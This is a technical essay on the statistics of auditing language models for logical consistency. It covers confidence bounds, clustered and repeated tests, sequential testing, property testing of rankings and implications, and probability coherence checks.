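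- The second gave a 50% chance to a rate of exactly zero and spread the rest evenly from 0% to 100%. This auditor is now 99.7% sure that the model never breaks the rule, because most of the alternatives were terrible models that would have failed early.
- The third thought the rate was either zero or 0.1%, with a 50% chance of each. This auditor is now only 57% sure that the model never breaks the rule, because a model with a rate of 0.1% would pass 299 tests 74% of the time.

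Auditors who start with different priors can correctly calculate different results from the same sample. A Bayesian audit report therefore has to state its prior, so that readers can judge whether they share it. A confidence bound needs no prior, but it doesn't give the probability that the model's true rate of inconsistency is below the bound. Its confidence level is how often the method would produce a correct bound over repeated samples.

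### Samples with violations

When a sample includes violations, auditors can use a method that the statisticians C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. If there are k violations in n tests, the upper bound is the rate p at which a result of k or fewer violations would have a probability of exactly 5%:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. With k = 0, only the first term remains and the equation becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. One violation in 299 tests raises the upper bound from 1.0% to 1.6%. To rule out a rate of 1%, an auditor needs 473 tests if the plan allows one violation and 628 if it allows two.

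The lower limit works the same way, using the probability of k or more violations. For a two-sided 95% confidence interval, the auditor allows 2.5% at each end. If the sample has no violations, the lower limit is zero, because a model that never fails would give the same result.

Many evaluations of language models use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution, which for a two-sided 95% interval is

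k/n ± 1.96 √( (k/n)(1 − k/n) / n ).

The formula works well for thousands of tests with a moderate violation rate but badly for small samples and rare failures. If every test passes, it gives 0% ± 0%, as if the auditor had proved that the model never fails. Bowyer and colleagues checked the formula on simulated data, where they knew the true values. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

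"Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion" (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) finds that Clopper–Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary, and recommends either a Bayesian interval or one devised by Edwin Wilson in 1927. But a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval will contain the true proportion at least 95% of the time, which seems more important for an audit that other people will rely on.

Hoeffding's bound, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, is useful for planning because it gives a margin of error in advance, whatever the violation rate turns out to be. The probability that the observed rate misses the true rate by t or more is at most

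2e^(−2nt²).

Setting Hoeffding's bound, 2exp(−2nt²), equal to 0.05 gives n = ln(40) / (2t²), so a margin of three percentage points in either direction requires 2,050 tests. Unlike the Clopper–Pearson method, which only handles counts, the bound works for any score between 0 and 1. An auditor could therefore use it for the average size of a violation, such as the distance between 1 and the sum of a model's probabilities for a statement and its negation.

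Hoeffding's bound is loose when violations are rare because it does not account for the smaller variance of the count. An auditor using its one-sided version would need 14,979 passes, instead of 299, to rule out a violation rate of 1%.

### Results from 350 question families

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) provides real data for trying these methods. The dataset has 350 families of five questions, each made up of a base question and four reformulations. In one base question, the premises are that if it is raining, the ground is wet, and that it is raining. The model has to answer whether the ground is wet. One reformulation replaces the first premise with its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". Another changes the final question to whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet.

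The audit covered five models, two of them with reasoning both off and on, making seven configurations. A family passes only if all five of its answers match an answer key. This tests accuracy as well as consistency, because five wrong answers that are consistent with each other would fail. The statistics are the same as for a pure consistency test.

Gu and Chen use the normal formula and report a 5.1-point margin of error for GPT-5.4-mini, which failed 139 families. The table shows upper bounds at 95% confidence for this result and three others.

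| Result | Violations | Normal formula | Clopper–Pearson | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, all families | 139 of 350 (39.7%) | 44.0% | 44.2% | 46.3% |
| o4-mini, all families | 11 of 350 (3.1%) | 4.7% | 5.1% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, De Morgan | 2 of 50 (4.0%) | 8.6% | 12.1% | 21.3% |
| Each of the other six configurations, De Morgan | 0 of 50 (0%) | 0% | 5.8% | 17.3% |

The three methods nearly agree for GPT-5.4-mini, where violations are common, and disagree most in the last row. Six of the seven configurations scored 100% on De Morgan's laws, which are rules such as "not (A and B)" being equivalent to "not A or not B". But these laws apply to only 50 of the 350 families, so each perfect score is consistent with a violation rate of up to 5.8%. Calculating the bound from all 350 families would wrongly give 0.9%.

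A perfect score on a small sample can support a weaker claim than an imperfect score on a larger one. The reasoning model o4-mini scored 98.6% on contrapositives, failing four of the 290 families they apply to. The upper bound on its failure rate is 3.1% for contrapositives, compared with 5.8% for De Morgan's laws, where its score was perfect.

Adding up the six perfect scores and claiming 300 passes would also be wrong. Each configuration answered the same 50 families, so the results provide little evidence about other families. The pooled figure would also be an average over the configurations, when a user normally wants to know about one of them.

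Readers sometimes have to work out the sample size for themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.1% on a reformulation that should apply to 60 families, but no whole number out of 60 gives that percentage. Forty-nine out of 59 does, so one family was probably missing, perhaps because of one of the five unclear answers Gemini gave in 1,750 questions.

These bounds also assume a random sample. Gu and Chen generated their questions from templates and corrected them by hand, so there was no larger list to draw from. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) suggests treating such questions as a random draw from an imaginary, infinite set of similar questions. On that assumption, the 5.8% applies to the other De Morgan families that the same templates and editors might have produced. An audit that draws its questions at random from a stated population doesn't need this assumption.

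If the population is a finite list, the auditor can run fewer tests by never drawing the same one twice. On a list of 1,000 tests, about 260 passes are enough to rule out a violation rate of 1%. An auditor who runs the whole list has no sampling error, though repeat noise remains.

### Overlapping triples

All of these formulas except the one for a finite list assume independent tests, and an audit of transitivity can easily break this assumption. Suppose an auditor picks 20 jokes at random from a large collection and asks a model to compare every pair. This takes 190 comparisons and produces 1,140 triples to check for cycles. Each comparison appears in 18 triples, so one stray answer can make up to 18 of them circular.

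If all 1,140 triples pass, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 0.26% on the violation rate. But this is much too low for the whole collection, because the auditor has tried only 20 jokes. Those jokes provide only six triples with no joke in common, and six passes give an upper bound of 39%. The other triples add some information, but there is no simple formula for how much.

The auditor can avoid the problem by drawing three new jokes for each test. Ruling out a violation rate of 1% then takes 299 triples, or 897 comparisons. The formulas can also hold when some triples share a joke. For example, if the audit population is the triples from a fixed list of 20 jokes, they hold if the auditor draws triples independently from that list and asks for each comparison afresh.

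### Variants of the same question

Tests are also not independent when several of them are variants of one question. If a model misunderstands the original, it may fail many of the variants too. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of variants of each question and ρ is the correlation between the results for two variants of the same question. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If ρ is 0, every variant counts as a separate test. If ρ is 1, all the variants of a question count as one.

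In the 2023 bail experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo's decision moved in the wrong direction for 78 of 1,560 defendants. Fluri and colleagues compared each defendant with ten variants, five with a better record and five with a worse one, for a total of 15,600 comparisons, but counted a defendant only once however many variants failed. They didn't report how many variants failed for each defendant, so the design effect could be almost anything up to 10. The table assumes that every affected defendant had the same number of failing variants.

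| Failing variants per affected defendant | Violation rate over 15,600 comparisons | ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | −0.01 | 0.95 | 16,300 |
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.10 | 1.9 | 8,100 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.43 | 4.9 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 5.0% | 1.00 | 10 | 1,560 |

Counting defendants avoids the problem, because each defendant is a separate case. The violation rate is then 78 out of 1,560, or 5.0%, with an upper bound of 6.0%. But a defendant counts as a violation if at least one of ten variants fails, so the rate would probably have been lower with five variants and higher with 20. The auditor therefore has to report the number of variants as part of the test's definition.

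The correlation is often large. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks, with and without allowing for related questions. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, allowing for them made the standard error about three times as large. On MGSM, which consists of 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the standard error was 1.88 times as large. Squaring that figure gives a design effect of about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups of related questions alongside the number of questions.

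If the auditor has the individual results, resampling is an alternative to estimating ρ. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a typical procedure, known as a cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw original questions at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the real sample.
2. Include all the variants of each question drawn, and include them twice if the question comes up twice.
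3. Calculate the violation rate.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Li and colleagues used this method to keep the three negation pairs from each item together. Qwen's first-token answers broke one of the two laws in 41.7% of pairs, with an interval of 36.7% to 46.5%. Treating the 480 pairs as independent would have given 37.3% to 46.1%, so the correlation within items made little difference in this case.

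Resampling doesn't work when there are no violations, because every resample also has none and the interval shrinks to zero. The simplest safe option is to count each original question as one test. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) took this approach with an automated evaluator that produced no false alarms on 20 physical components, giving an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Counting each component separately under different operating conditions gave 54 cases and a bound of 5.4%, but the paper based its verdict on the 20 components.

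### Several rules at once

An auditor who tests ten rules and calculates a 95% bound for each has ten chances to be wrong. If the violation rate were 1% for every rule and the auditor ran 299 tests of each, the model would have a 40% chance of passing every test for at least one rule.

To be 95% confident that all ten bounds hold, the auditor can divide the 5% chance of error equally among them. Each bound then needs 99.5% confidence, which takes

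ln(0.005) / ln(0.99) = 527.2, or 528 passes.

The Bonferroni correction raises the total number of tests from 2,990 to 5,280. It works even if the results for different rules are correlated, because the probability that at least one bound is wrong can't exceed the sum of the ten separate probabilities.

The correction also covers a choice made after seeing the results. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), a developer picks one of several prompts for a safety filter. The method splits the allowed error equally among the prompts' Clopper–Pearson bounds on missed attacks, so the guarantee holds whichever prompt the developer picks. An auditor who tests ten rules and highlights the best result needs the same correction.

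Auditing ten rules instead of one doesn't always require more tests per rule. If the auditor will certify a model only if it passes every test for all ten rules, 299 tests per rule are enough. The certificate is wrong only if at least one rule has a violation rate of 1% or more, and the model would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all the tests for that rule.

The auditor can run fewer tests by drawing the rule at random for each one. After 299 passes in total, the auditor can rule out an average violation rate of 1% across the ten rules. But one rule could still have a violation rate of almost 10% if the other nine had none.

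### Repeated audits

The same problem arises when a model takes an audit more than once. A model with a violation rate of 1% has only a 5% chance of passing a 299-test audit, but if a developer commissions ten such audits, each with a new sample, the chance of passing at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0495)¹⁰ = 40%.

If the developer publishes only the one successful audit out of ten, readers will see 299 passes and no violations. Nothing in that report is false, and its auditor may not know about the other nine audits. All ten together would include about 30 violations in 2,990 tests, a rate of about 1%. The same problem can arise if the developer adjusts the model slightly after each failed audit without making it more consistent.

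The best protection is for the developer to register every audit before it starts and publish all the results. If the number of attempts isn't known in advance, the auditor can reduce the allowed chance of error each time, for example by starting at 2.5% and halving it for each later attempt, so that the total never exceeds 5%. A model would then need 368 passes on its first attempt and 437 on its second.

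### Stopping early

An auditor who plans to certify a model only after 299 straight passes can stop at the first violation. The model has already failed, so stopping can't lead to a false pass. It also saves a lot of queries on bad models, since one with a violation rate of 10% fails after ten tests on average. But the tests up to that point give a poor estimate of the violation rate. If the first violation comes on the third test, the observed rate is one in three, but the true rate may be much lower.

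Extending the sample after a bad result increases the chance of passing a model that should fail. Suppose the auditor finds one violation in 299 tests and, because an audit of 473 tests allows one violation, runs 174 more. If they all pass, the usual formula gives a bound below 1%. But a model with a violation rate of exactly 1% now has two chances to pass, so its probability of passing is 7.6% instead of 5%. If the auditor is also willing to continue to 628 tests and allow two violations, that probability rises to 9.3%.

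Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test after every observation is certain to get a false positive eventually. They use sequential methods instead, which allow the auditor to stop at any time. These methods work like a series of bets. In a consistency audit, the auditor could start with £1 and bet against the claim that the violation rate is 1% or more:

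- After each pass, the money is multiplied by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009.
- After each violation, it is multiplied by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.

Each multiplier is the probability of the result at a violation rate of 0.1% divided by its probability at 1%. On average, the auditor breaks even if the true rate is 1% and loses money if it is higher. Jean Ville's theorem implies that in either case the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. An auditor who reaches £20 can therefore stop and rule out a rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence, no matter how often they have checked.

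An audit that can continue after a violation takes 332 tests if there are no violations and 587 if there is one. The equivalent fixed plans take 299 and 473, so the option to continue requires more tests. An auditor could also bet on a violation rate of exactly zero. That bet reaches £20 after 299 passes but loses everything at the first violation, which makes it the same as the zero-failure audit.

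Sequential methods save the most queries when a model is clearly bad. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses them to detect companies that secretly replace the model a customer has paid for. When the company switched models in 30% of requests, detection took about 28 queries on average for a model of a different size from the same family and 68 for an unrelated one. When the company switched models every time, the averages were about 8 and 17. But when the only change was to a setting that controls randomness, the test almost never reached a conclusion within its 200-query limit.

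Zhou and colleagues designed their method for auditors who choose each test in light of earlier results. The method can show that a model has a weakness, but they warn that a model can pass the audit and still have one. In their simulations, models with real weaknesses often passed when the auditor's search strategy was poor. The £20 result above applies to the violation rate only if the auditor keeps drawing tests at random, because betting doesn't make a directed search random. For an auditor who monitors several rules continuously, *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) studies ways to combine several series of bets into one test.

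### An example of an audit report

The US standards agency NIST warns in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* that common ways of reporting AI benchmark results can rely on unstated assumptions or fail to measure uncertainty accurately. A consistency audit can avoid these problems with a short table, such as the example below for an imaginary model.

| | |
|---|---|
| Model | Model M, version of 1 September, default settings, no web access |
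| Population | Negation pairs for a fixed list of 12,000 yes/no questions about national statistics in 2030, each with the same chance of selection |
| Rule | The model should answer "yes" to exactly one of the two questions in each pair |
| Sample | 1,000 pairs about different statistics, with each question in a new conversation |
| Refusals | 40 pairs: 28 with two refusals and 12 with one |
| Violations | 6 of the 960 complete pairs (0.63%): 5 with two noes and 1 with two yeses |
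| Upper bound | 1.23% of complete pairs, at 95% confidence (Clopper–Pearson) |
| Stopping rule | Fixed sample of 1,000 pairs |
| Other audits | No earlier audits of this version and no other rules tested |

The auditor can summarise the result as follows: "At 95% confidence, Model M contradicts itself on no more than 1.23% of the negation pairs in this population that it answers in full." The qualifier "that it answers in full" matters because the model may have refused the questions it would have got wrong. Counting all 40 incomplete pairs as violations would give 46 violations in 1,000 pairs and raise the upper bound to about 5.8%.

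## From few violations to a nearly consistent model

An upper confidence bound is a limit on how often a model breaks a rule, but a developer who wants to repair the model may care more about how many of its answers would have to change. The distance from consistency is the smallest share of a model's answers that would have to change for all of them to satisfy the rule. This definition treats the answers as fixed, so for a model whose answers vary from run to run, it refers to the usual answer to each question.

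For negation pairs, a violation rate of v means a distance of v/2, because each answer belongs to only one pair and changing one of the two answers repairs a violating pair. Under most other rules, an answer is part of more than one check. When a model compares 50 items in pairs, for example, each comparison belongs to 48 triples, so changing one answer can repair many triples or break many others. For these rules, whether a low violation rate means a small distance depends on the rule.

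### What a property tester promises

Property testing, the branch of computer science mentioned in the first section, studies this question. A property tester has a distance ε, chosen in advance, and asks a small number of random questions. It must

- accept every consistent object with probability at least 2/3, and
- reject every object at distance ε or more with probability at least 2/3.

The tester may accept or reject objects in between. Some gap is unavoidable, because a tester that asks a few hundred questions will nearly always miss a single wrong answer among a million. The 2/3 probability of a correct verdict is a convention, and the auditor can bring it as close to 1 as needed by repeating the test and taking the majority verdict.

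A tester with one-sided error always accepts a consistent object, so it can reject only after finding a violation. The zero-failure audit in the previous section works this way. A tester with two-sided error may also reject on statistical evidence without finding a violation, and will sometimes reject a consistent object.

Both promises are awkward for language models because nearly all of them occasionally break any given rule. If ε is 5%, an ordinary tester may accept or reject a model at a distance of 0.1%, and a one-sided tester that asks enough questions will reject it. A tolerant tester uses two distances instead. It might have to accept every model within 1% of consistency and reject every model at 5% or more. *Near-Linear Lower Bounds for Testing Directed Acyclicity* (Czumaj, Peng and Wang, 2026) points out that tolerant testing is never easier than ordinary testing and often much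 harder.

### A rule for which the inference works

A hypothetical lamp has 20 switches, some of which may be dummies. The lamp is off when every switch is down, and flipping any working switch changes whether it is on, so it is on whenever an odd number of working switches are up. A model predicts whether the lamp is on for each of the 1,048,576 possible settings. The auditor doesn't know which switches work.

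The auditor draws two settings, x and y, at random and forms a third, x + y, in which a switch is up if it is up in exactly one of x and y. If the model is right about the lamp, it must output "on" for x + y if it does so for exactly one of x and y, and "off" otherwise. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised this test around 1990. A function that always passes it is called linear, and every such function follows the lamp rule for some set of working switches.

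A model's violation rate, the probability that it fails a random test, is at least its distance from the nearest linear function. If the violation rate is 1%, then changing at most 1% of the model's answers, or about 10,500, is enough to make them all consistent. The violation rate is also at most three times the distance, because a test fails only if at least one of its three answers needs changing, and each of x, y and x + y is equally likely to be any setting.

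These two limits are close enough for tolerant testing. A model at a distance of 1% fails at most 3% of tests, and a model at 5% fails at least 5%, so an auditor can tell them apart by estimating the violation rate accurately enough. An auditor who runs 299 tests (897 questions) and sees no failures can rule out a distance of 1% or more at 95% confidence, however many switches there are.

The proof is short. Write each answer f(x) as 1 for "off" and −1 for "on". A test passes if f(x)f(y)f(x + y) is 1 and fails if it is −1, so

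failure probability = ½ − ½ × the average of f(x)f(y)f(x + y).

For each set S of switches, let c(S) be the share of settings on which the model agrees with the lamp rule for S, minus the share on which it disagrees. The model's distance from that rule is ½ − ½c(S), so its distance from the nearest linear function is ½ − ½M, where M is the largest c(S).

By Fourier analysis, the squares of all the c(S) add up to 1, and the average of f(x)f(y)f(x + y) equals the sum of the cubes of the c(S). Since no c(S) is larger than M, the sum of the cubes is at most M times the sum of the squares, and so at most M. The failure probability is therefore at least ½ − ½M, which is the distance. The lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) credit this proof to Mihir Bellare and colleagues.

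The notes also show how to use a nearly linear model without retraining it. To find out whether the lamp is on in setting x, a user draws a random setting y, asks the model about y and x + y, and combines the two answers. If the model differs from a linear function on at most 1% of settings, this method gives that function's answer at least 98% of the time for every x, including settings where the model's direct answer differs from the function's. The linear function may still describe the wrong wiring.

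Longer tests can save questions. *Property Testing with Online Adversaries* (2023) analyses a version that adds up k random settings instead of two. For even k, the argument above shows that a model at distance ε fails with probability at least

½ − ½(1 − 2ε)^(k−1).

With 50 settings, a model at a distance of 1% fails at least 31% of the tests. Eight passes are therefore enough to rule out that distance at 95% confidence, using 408 questions instead of 897.

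In *Oracle-Checker Scheme for Evaluating a Generative Large Language Model*, Zeng, Wang and Ibbetson (2024) adapted the three-question test to a language model that extracts the entities in a sentence. They replace some of the entities with synonyms, then another set chosen at random, and then the entities that are in exactly one of the two sets. The three extractions must fit together as the three lamp answers do. A violation can mean that the model extracts one entity only when another is present.

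For these more general functions, Zeng and colleagues cite a lower bound of 3ε − 6ε² on the probability of failing a test, for distances ε up to a quarter. A function at a distance of 0.1 from linear therefore passes ten tests at most 6.4% of the time. Zeng and colleagues interpret ten passes as a probability of about 0.936 that the function is within 0.1 of linear, which is the misreading of confidence described in the previous section. Sampling also reduces the work only slightly in this application, because a sentence with four entities has only 16 versions and an auditor could check them all.

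Even the lamp result depends on having two values. *Low Soundness Linearity Testing on the Half-Slice* (2026) notes that the plain test doesn't give good guarantees of agreement over number systems in general, and uses a modified test that multiplies the inputs by random constants.

Linear functions are easy to test because they are rigid. Two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all settings, so a model can't follow one on some settings and another on the rest without failing many of the tests that combine settings from both groups. A ranking is much less rigid, because one part can be rearranged without changing the rest.

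### The same violation rate, very different distances

An earlier section described a model that ranks 50 items perfectly except that it prefers the bottom item to the top one. It fails 48 of the 19,600 triples, or 0.24%. Changing one of its 1,225 comparisons makes it consistent, so its distance is 0.08%.

Suppose a model's items fall into ten equal blocks, each containing thousands of items. The model always prefers an item from a higher block to one from a lower block, but its preference between any two items in the same block is random but fixed. A cycle can occur only if all three items come from the same block. About 1 in 100 randomly drawn triples meet this condition, and a quarter of those are cycles, so the violation rate is about 0.25%.

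This model has almost the same violation rate, but it is much further from consistency. About 10% of all pairs lie within a block, and even the best ranking of a block agrees with only slightly more than half of the coin tosses. A block of m items has m! possible rankings but 2^(m(m−1)/2) possible sets of answers, so when m is large, almost no set of answers is close to any ranking. Making the model consistent would require changing nearly half of the answers within blocks, or about 5% of all answers.

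With k blocks instead of ten, the violation rate is 1/(4k²) and the distance is about 1/(2k), which is the square root of the violation rate.

| Blocks | Violation rate | Distance from consistency | Passes needed to rule out that violation rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.25% | 25% | 47 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 5% | 1,197 |
| 50 | 0.01% | 1% | 29,956 |

A model that needs more repair can even have the lower violation rate. Suppose a model ranks everything correctly except that it prefers every item in the bottom 7% of the list to every item in the top 7%. It fails about 2.5% of triples, ten times as many as the ten-block model, but changing about 1% of its answers would repair it. So a count of failing triples can't serve as a tolerant test that accepts models needing 1% of their answers changed and rejects models needing 5%.

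### How large the distance can be

The violation rate bounds the distance from above and below. With n items, each comparison appears in n − 2 triples, so changing one answer can repair at most n − 2 cycles. The distance is therefore at least a third of the violation rate, and in the 50-item example it is exactly a third.

The upper limit comes from graph theory, where a set of items with a preference between every two is called a tournament. Removal lemmas show that if removing every copy of a small pattern takes many changes, there must be many copies. *Unavoidable patterns* (Fox and Sudakov, 2008) proves such a lemma for cycles of three. If making a tournament of n items consistent takes at least εn² reversals, the tournament contains at least cε²n³ such cycles, where c is a fixed constant. The exponent 2 on ε is the best possible, because the violation rate in the blocks above also shrinks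 with the square of the distance.

The proof works like a sorting program. It picks an item that belongs to few cycles and that both wins and loses a sizable share of its comparisons. It puts the items that beat this one on one side and the items that lose to it on the other, then reverses the comparisons that contradict this split. Each reversed comparison corresponds to one cycle through the chosen item, so there are few of them. It then splits each side the same way, until the groups are so small that reversing half of the comparisons inside them adds few reversals.

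Fox and Sudakov's explicit bound is 27√(nt) reversals for a tournament with t cycles. In terms of shares, a violation rate of v guarantees a distance of at most about

22√v.

For a violation rate of 0.25%, this gives 110%, which is uninformative. To guarantee a distance below 5%, the auditor would have to rule out a violation rate of about 0.0005%, which takes about 580,000 passes. Fox and Sudakov did not seriously try to find the best constant, so the true requirement is probably much lower. It can't be below the 1,197 passes in the table, because the ten-block model exists.

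### Better tests for rankings

Auditors can detect cycles more reliably by drawing a small set of items and comparing every pair in it. With 30 items from the ten-block model, this takes 435 comparisons and finds at least one cycle more than 99% of the time. Using the same number of comparisons to check 145 separate triples finds one only 30% of the time. A model with a true ranking always passes, so the test has one-sided error. Michael Bender and Dana Ron showed in 2002 that the number of comparisons needed to test for cycles in this setting grows as 1/ε² and does not depend on the length of the list.

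An auditor can also compare the model's choices with a single ranking. The auditor draws two items at random, asks the model to score each separately, and then asks which it prefers. The test passes if the model prefers the item with the higher score, and a tie in the scores counts as a failure. The scores define a ranking of the whole list, even though the auditor asks for only a few of them. The share of comparisons that disagree with this ranking can't be smaller than the distance to the nearest ranking. So 299 passes rule out a distance of 1% or more at 95% confidence, for a list of any length. Failures are weaker evidence, because the model's comparisons might follow a different ranking from the one its scores define.

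### Choosing which implications to test

When the auditor knows in advance which statements imply which, the choice of pairs matters just as much. Suppose a forecaster gives the probability that a share index will close above each of 1,000 levels. The probabilities must not rise as the level rises, but the forecaster gives 40% for each of the lower 500 levels and 60% for each of the upper 500.

An auditor who compares neighbouring levels finds one violation in 999 pairs, or 0.1%, while one who draws two levels at random finds violations in half of all pairs. The forecaster would have to change half of its answers to become consistent, so the rate for neighbouring levels badly understates its inconsistency.

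Random pairs are not always better, since in some networks of implications most pairs have no logical connection. Yoshida (2026), in *Testing Monotonicity of Real-Valued Functions on DAGs*, combines the two methods. One of the testers samples direct links, and also draws two random groups of statements and checks every implication between them. For n statements with m direct links, the number of questions grows no faster than

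m^(1/3) / ε^(2/3).

An older tester needs about √(n/ε) questions. For a million statements, a million direct links and an ε of 1%, that is about 10,000 questions, compared with about 2,200 for the newer tester, leaving out constant factors. Both methods need far fewer questions than there are statements. Yoshida proves that for some networks of implications, no tester that fixes its questions in advance can do much better than √(n/ε).

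### When most comparisons are missing

The guarantee for cycles of three requires an answer for every pair. Once some comparisons may be missing, no fixed power of the distance gives a lower limit on the share of cycles, according to *The Removal Lemma for Tournaments* (Fox, Gishboliner and colleagues, 2017). The limits that mathematicians can prove for that case shrink too fast with the distance to be useful for planning an audit. When comparisons are missing, longer cycles can also exist without any cycle of three, as an earlier section showed.

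The problem gets even harder when each item has links to only a few others. Suppose a model lists, for each of n lessons, up to three that a student must take first. If the lists form a cycle, leading from a lesson back to itself, no order of study works. The auditor can ask for the prerequisites of any lesson but can't ask which lessons depend on it. The question is how many lists the auditor must see to tell a model with no cycles from one where a fixed share of the links would have to be removed to eliminate all cycles.

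Computer scientists call this testing acyclicity in the unidirectional bounded-degree model. An auditor who asks for all n lists can find any cycle by computer. Nobody has found a tester that needs substantially fewer, and a series of papers has raised the proven minimum. Bender and Ron proved the first lower limits in 2002, and Chen, Randolph, Servedio and Sun raised one of them in 2022. Yoshida's *Lower Bounds for Testing Directed Acyclicity in the Unidirectional Bounded-Degree Model* (April 2026) claimed higher limits for both one-sided and two-sided testers. Czumaj and colleagues then reported that they could not verify either proof, and gave a simple algorithm that needs only about √n queries on the graphs used for the one-sided claim.

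Their own result is stronger than either claim. For every η between 0 and 1, there is a distance at which a tester needs at least on the order of n^(1−η) queries. The table shows what each limit implies if the number of lessons grows a thousandfold, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Result | Error | Queries grow at least as fast as | Increase for 1,000 times as many items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Ron | one-sided | n^(1/2) | 32 times |
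| Bender and Ron | two-sided | n^(1/3) | 10 times |
| Chen, Randolph, Servedio and Sun | one-sided | n^(5/9) | 46 times |
| Yoshida (disputed) | one-sided | n^(2/3) | 100 times |
| Yoshida (disputed) | two-sided | n^(1/2) | 32 times |
| Czumaj and colleagues, with η = 0.1 | two-sided | n^(0.9) | 500 times |

The limit of Czumaj and colleagues applies both to testers that choose each query based on earlier answers and to testers that reject on statistical evidence alone. It holds even if each item has at most two incoming and two outgoing links. In the hard cases, all the cycles lie in a core, and the region around it has no cycles but looks much the same up close. Because the cycles are long, an auditor who follows links from one item sees only branching paths that never seem to loop back.

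These results describe how the worst-case number of queries grows, with unknown constants, so they don't give a number for any particular list. A real model's mistakes may be much easier to find than a cycle hidden on purpose. The distance in the theorem also depends on η, which leaves open whether some tester needs substantially fewer than n queries at a fixed distance. If the auditor can ask about links in both directions, the theorem doesn't apply, but a one-sided tester still needs at least on the order of √n queries.

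Yoshida proves that the number of queries needed for tolerant testing grows at least in proportion to n, and Czumaj and colleagues cite this result without objection. In the worst case, an auditor therefore can't tell a model with few bad links from one with many without seeing a fixed share of all the lists. This limit matters most for language models, since a model that lists prerequisites for 100,000 lessons will surely make a few mistakes. With a few thousand lessons, the simplest approach is to ask for every list.

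### Sets that fail only as a whole

Some inconsistencies don't show up in any small test. Suppose a model accepts that a key is in one of 20 drawers, but also accepts, for each drawer, that the key is not in it. These 21 statements can't all be true, but any 20 of them can, because the key could be in the drawer whose statement is left out, or outside the drawers if the first statement is left out. The model therefore passes any test that uses 20 or fewer of these answers. With 1,000 drawers, it would pass even a test of 1,000 answers.

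Here one changed answer would repair the set, and the preface paradox suggests that such answers can be reasonable. That defense does not apply to inconsistent probabilities, and their distance from consistency can be large. Suppose exactly one of 20 candidates will win an election and the model gives each of them a 10% chance. The answers add up to 200%, but any ten of them add up to only 100%, so tests of ten or fewer candidates have a violation rate of 0%. Making the full set consistent would require changing at least ten of the 20 answers, for instance to zero, so the distance is 50%.

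Andrews proposes a check that covers the whole set at once. It rests on a theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti: a set of probabilities fits some probability distribution if and only if nobody can combine bets at those odds into a certain profit. A computer can look for such bets directly. It lists every possible state of the world, as far as the questions distinguish them, and chooses a stake b for each event, positive to bet on the event and negative to bet against it. If the model gives the event a probability of p, the bettor gains

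b(1 − p) if it happens, and −bp if it doesn't.

The absolute values of the stakes may add up to at most 1. Within that limit, the computer finds the stakes that maximize the bettor's profit in the worst state. This is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve efficiently. The maximum profit is zero exactly when the model's probabilities are coherent.

In the election, the bettor sells the model 20 tickets at 10p each, one for each candidate, and each ticket pays £1 if its candidate wins. The bettor takes in £2 and pays out £1 whoever wins, a profit of 5p per ticket.

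The program also catches inconsistencies that a list of simple rules can miss. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that tomorrow will be warm, 70% that it will be rainy and 40% that it will be both. Each pair of answers is coherent, and "both" is less probable than either part, as it should be. The auditor never asked about "warm or rainy", but the three answers together imply a 110% chance of it (80 + 70 − 40), so no probability distribution fits them. The guaranteed profit is a third of the excess ten points, or about 3.3p for each £1 of stakes.

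By linear programming duality, this profit equals the distance from the answers to the nearest coherent set, measured by the largest change to any one answer. In the weather example, it is enough to lower the first two answers and raise the third, each by 3.3 percentage points. In the election example, every candidate moves from 10% to 5%.

Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, study a family of such distances, each measuring how far a set of probabilities is from the nearest coherent set. The choice of distance affects the repair. If the probabilities of several exclusive outcomes don't add up to 1, correcting them under one distance they discuss, based on information theory, shifts them all equally in log-odds, so an answer of 1% moves much less than an answer of 50%. Counting changed answers, by contrast, treats a correction of one percentage point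 the same as a correction of 50.

### Answers the auditor never collected

Most of the probability checks in earlier sections test one rule at a time, and a model can pass each of them while its answers conflict as a set. But if the linear program in Andrews's check finds no profitable bets, no other test of coherence can find a fault in the same answers. The shopping rule from an earlier section has the same property. Sydney Afriat proved that purchases satisfy it if and only if some set of preferences explains them all.

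The guarantee covers only the answers collected. Given just the first two weather answers, 80% for warm and 70% for rainy, the program finds nothing wrong. Coherence requires an answer between 50% and 70% for "both", but the program can't check whether the model would give one. In the election example, an auditor who asks about only ten candidates gets a perfect result, even though an eleventh would expose the problem.

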